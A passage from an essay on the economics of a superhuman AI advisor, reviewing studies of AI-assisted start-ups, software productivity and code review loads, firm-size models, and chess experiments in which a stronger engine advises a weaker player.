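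The full model, in which wages and firms can adjust, gives the same pattern. AI that can only assist benefits the least knowledgeable people most, while autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable and leads to more total output. Ide and Talamàs assume in their main analysis that the AI is not superintelligent, but the small example can be extended to an advisor whose knowledge is 1. With that advisor, the novice and the expert each solve all 20 of their problems. The holder would then gain nothing by choosing people for their knowledge, but 50 people could still solve only 1,000 problems. To solve more, the holder would need more people or an AI that can work autonomously.

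The example assumes that anyone who asks for help can use the answer. The Kenyan owners had to choose from a list of suggestions and then carry them out, and a weaker owner may do both badly. A superhuman advisor could probably make the choice for them. Hand-picking the team would then matter mainly for getting people with the skills and reliability to follow the plan, since a better drawing does not stop a machinist from ruining one part in 20.

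Evidence from programming is mixed too. *Who is using AI to code* (2026) finds that experienced developers became more productive with AI and moved more readily into new areas, while those early in their careers saw no significant gains. The company study by He and colleagues, described below, found no significant difference between junior and senior engineers. Both studies deal largely with AI that writes code, so they are only indirect evidence about who benefits from advice.

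People may also refuse advice they could use. *AI as Strategist*, a mathematical model of decisions in organisations, compares control and influence as ways of getting people to act. It assumes that AI is strongest where there is plenty of data and lacks credibility where decisions depend on judgment. In the model, an AI strategist needs less formal authority where its analysis is better, because people are readier to believe it there. The holder can order a hired team to follow a plan that looks odd, but an outside agency would need a reason to trust the plan. This strengthens the case for having a patron when the advice is hard to check.

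### Start-ups that learned where to use AI

Firms can have good AI tools and still not know what to do with them. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) studied this in a field experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. Every firm received access to leading models, credits to pay for them and technical training (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*). A randomly chosen group also saw case studies of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The rest attended workshops on general entrepreneurship.

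Compared with the control group, the firms that saw the case studies found 44 percent more uses for AI, completed 12 percent more tasks and were 18 percent more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They wanted 39.5 percent less outside investment, while their demand for labour did not change. These are large effects to get from case studies, though the gains were greatest among the top tenth of firms and the programme lasted only ten weeks. Young companies often have little revenue, so a few new contracts can nearly double it. One firm went from no revenue to $40,000 with four customers.

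The experiment is encouraging for the holder of an advisor because the researchers changed only what the firms knew. A superhuman advisor could presumably write better case studies, tailored to each firm. But much of what the firms learned was where to use AI. One field services company replaced its dispatcher, bookkeeper, scheduler and collections staff with a chain of AI modules. Information was the scarce input because cheap AI labour was already available. The result therefore overstates what the same information would do for a team with only people to act on it.

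A much larger set of launches suggests that AI has helped people start alone more than it has helped them do very well alone. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (Kim, Kang and Song, 2026) examines 160,143 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new technology products for users to vote on. From 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 2025, launches by solo founders grew nearly 90 percent more than launches by teams. Teams' share of all launches fell by two percentage points, but their share of the daily top ten rose from 50 to 53 percent. Most of that rise came from teams of more than three.

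The study compares periods before and after ChatGPT's release, so other changes over those years may have affected the results. A team of five may also know more people who will vote for its product, which would make its work look better than it is. About 97 percent of the solo products launched after ChatGPT had no update within a year, up from 95.1 percent before, so many were probably quick experiments. The results are weak evidence against relying on one person with an AI, and even weaker evidence against relying on a hand-picked team of 50.

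### More code than finished software

The most evidence on AI labour comes from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally check before accepting. The monthly number per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

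Part of that rise occurred across the whole company, including among people who did not use AI. He and colleagues compare each developer's output before and after adoption and reach a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times, though some of their other methods give smaller effects. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so some of the estimated effect may come from the heaviest users' enthusiasm rather than from AI. The company strongly encouraged AI use and set no limits on it, so the result is closer to an upper bound for the industry than to an average. By the end, the company attributed about 90 percent of its pull requests to AI.

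Reviewers could not keep up because the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, which roughly doubled the load on each reviewer. The share of changes reviewed by any human fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, though that measure would miss defects nobody had yet noticed. An AI that only gave advice would put less strain on reviewers because people would still write the code, but the team would also produce much less code.

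If an advisor made a team 1.46 times as fast, and 80 percent of a plan's time could move inside the team, the earlier formula gives an overall speedup of about 1.3 times. That is a generous estimate for an advisor, because the 1.46 comes mainly from AI that does the work and is based on pull requests rather than finished plans.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured whether AI tools lead to more finished software as well as more code. It covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Three generations of tools together raised the number of commits, or saved batches of changes, by 180 percent. The number of projects rose by 50 percent, and releases, the finished versions that developers make available, rose by only 30 percent.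 The number of new apps also rose in most of the four app marketplaces studied, but their total use in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of them.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a version of Kremer's weak-link argument. Each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with new human effort, and one can make up for a shortage of the other only to a limited extent. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that the two are hard to swap. If both matter equally at the start, output Y from one stage is

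Y = (½X^(−3) + ½H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where X is the work arriving from the previous stage and H is human effort at this one, and both begin at 1. Doubling X raises output by 21 percent. Raising it tenfold, or without limit, increases output by about 26 percent. Code piles up while people decide what to test and release.

The study is not a randomised trial, so its results may partly reflect developers adopting a tool just before a busy period, though the matching should remove some of that bias. An earlier randomised trial of agentic tools, which both teams cite, found that AI made experienced open-source developers 19 percent slower. The large figures for code overstate what a holder with only an advisor would gain, because the advisor writes no files. The small figure for releases could be too low, since a superhuman advisor might help most with the decisions that hold up a release.

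### Whether organisations shrink or grow

An AI that makes each person more productive could let a firm do the same work with fewer people, or make it worth hiring more. Recent models differ on this, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) supports smaller teams. It assumes that AI agents can do the familiar parts of a task but that a fixed share needs human judgment. That share limits the whole task, as the outside share limited a plan in Amdahl's law. A task twice as large therefore takes twice as much human effort. Better agents reduce the effort per unit of work, but total human effort still grows with the task as long as any share needs judgment.

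A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this affects team size. Suppose a project takes 4,000 hours of work, of which 800 need judgment and 3,200 are routine, and each team member adds two hours of coordination to the schedule. If people must do H hours of the work, a team of n finishes in H/n + 2n hours. The fastest team has √(H/2) members.

| Help available | Hours left for people | Fastest team | Time to finish |
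|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 45 | 179 hours |
| Advice replaces all the judgment | 3,200 | 40 | 160 hours |
| The same advice also halves the routine work | 1,600 | 28 | 113 hours |
| Agents do all the routine work | 800 | 20 | 80 hours |

Advice that only answers the hard questions saves about a tenth of the time, because most of the hours went to routine work. Advice that finds a shorter plan saves much more, and on a project that depends heavily on judgment it might save more than the agents do. The agents make the fastest team smaller only if the project stays the same size. If the holder uses them to attempt a project four times as large, the fastest team grows from 20 people back to 40, and the work takes twice as long.

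*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes competence, how well each worker does the job, from coordination, how well workers combine their efforts. Greater competence raises output in firms of every size but doesn't change the best size. Better coordination makes larger firms worthwhile. In the paper's example, coders are most productive in firms of six. Two such firms together produce 59.5 units, while one firm of 12 produces 57.2, because the extra friction outweighs the benefit of dividing the work more finely. If advice made every coder 20 percent more productive, both totals would rise by 20 percent and six would still be the best size. AI agents that can be copied need not have the same frictions, so a firm made of them might keep benefiting from growth.

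*The Headless Firm* (2026) also starts from cheaper coordination but predicts that large integrated firms will become optional. In this scenario, specialised agents inside and outside the firm work together through shared technical rules. If the cost of checking their work depends on the number of tasks rather than the number of parties interacting, a company no longer has to own an activity to coordinate it. The paper has not tested this hypothesis on changes in firm size over time. It also names forces that could bring work back into large organisations, such as dependence on a dominant platform and the need for somebody to accept legal liability.

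*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) gives reasons to expect firms to grow. A firm with more data can improve its agents and copy the improvement to all of them, so its costs may fall as it expands. Easier coordination may also let one firm enter many markets.

These papers differ mostly on where AI makes coordination easier. If AI makes it easier to manage people and agents within a firm, the firm can grow. If AI makes it easier to deal with outsiders, Coase's reasoning favours a small firm that buys what it needs. *The Novelty Bottleneck* instead gets smaller teams by holding the task fixed while agents take over more of it. An advisor could help a manager direct 500 people or help a team of 50 deal with ten times as many suppliers, so none of the models settles whether the advisor's holder should expand the firm or keep it small. The models built on agents also overstate how far a holder with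 only advice could shrink the team, because people would still have to do the routine work.

Evidence from actual firms gives some support to the idea that AI allows smaller teams. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compared start-ups built around AI with others of the same industry and age. According to figures reprinted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the AI start-ups were 25 percent smaller and had about 15 percent lower shares of managers and entry-level workers, but investors valued them about the same. AI may not explain the whole difference, since founders who prefer small teams may also be the ones who build AI companies. A major reason for the difference was that these firms built AI into the product they sold, where it did work that other firms would need staff to do. Advice to the founders would not have the same effect.

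### An advisor far better than its user

Most of these trials concerned software or office work, where the finished product is often a file, so their results probably overstate the gains for a team that has to build aircraft. But none of the trials gave workers an advisor far better than every expert, so the results also understate what superhuman advice could add to the team's decisions.

Chess provides narrow evidence of how much far better advice can help. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) set two equal chess programs of modest strength against each other and let a helper stronger than the world champion suggest a few moves to one of them. With a win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5, the program playing white averaged 0.515 without help. One move from the helper at a well-chosen moment raised that average to 0.705, and two raised it to 0.822.

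On the usual rating scale, these scores correspond to gains of about 140 points for help on one move and 255 for help on two. The helper was rated 1,690 points above the player. So the player won many more games with a little excellent advice but remained far weaker than the helper, because it still had to make all the other moves itself.

Timing mattered a great deal. One suggestion at a random moment gave an average of 0.512, no better than no help, and five at random moments gave 0.585, less than a single well-timed one. Keren's helper watched the whole game and decided when to speak. An oracle that waits for questions depends on its user to notice the important moment, unless the user keeps describing the situation and asking whether anything needs attention.

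Keren's experiment probably overstates the value of a few pieces of advice in ordinary work. The helper could see everything on the board, and the player carried out each suggestion perfectly and without effort. Both players were programs, so the experiment doesn't account for people misunderstanding advice. But it allowed at most five suggestions per game, whereas a holder could consult an advisor every day.

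People often cannot follow up a strong move. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that a chess engine's evaluations are often of limited practical use to human players, because a position evaluated as winning may require a long series of exact moves that most people would not find. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) argues that a human advised by an oracle would beat other humans more often if the oracle's advice accounted for which positions people find difficult, as well as which moves are objectively best.

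The strongest player may not be the best advisor. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) tested this in versions of chess where a powerful program shares the play with a much weaker partner. In these games, programs designed to suit the partner beat a conventional engine that was stronger at ordinary chess. An AI advisor that adapted to its team in the same way would need to know a good deal about the 50 people on it, including the mistakes they tend to make.
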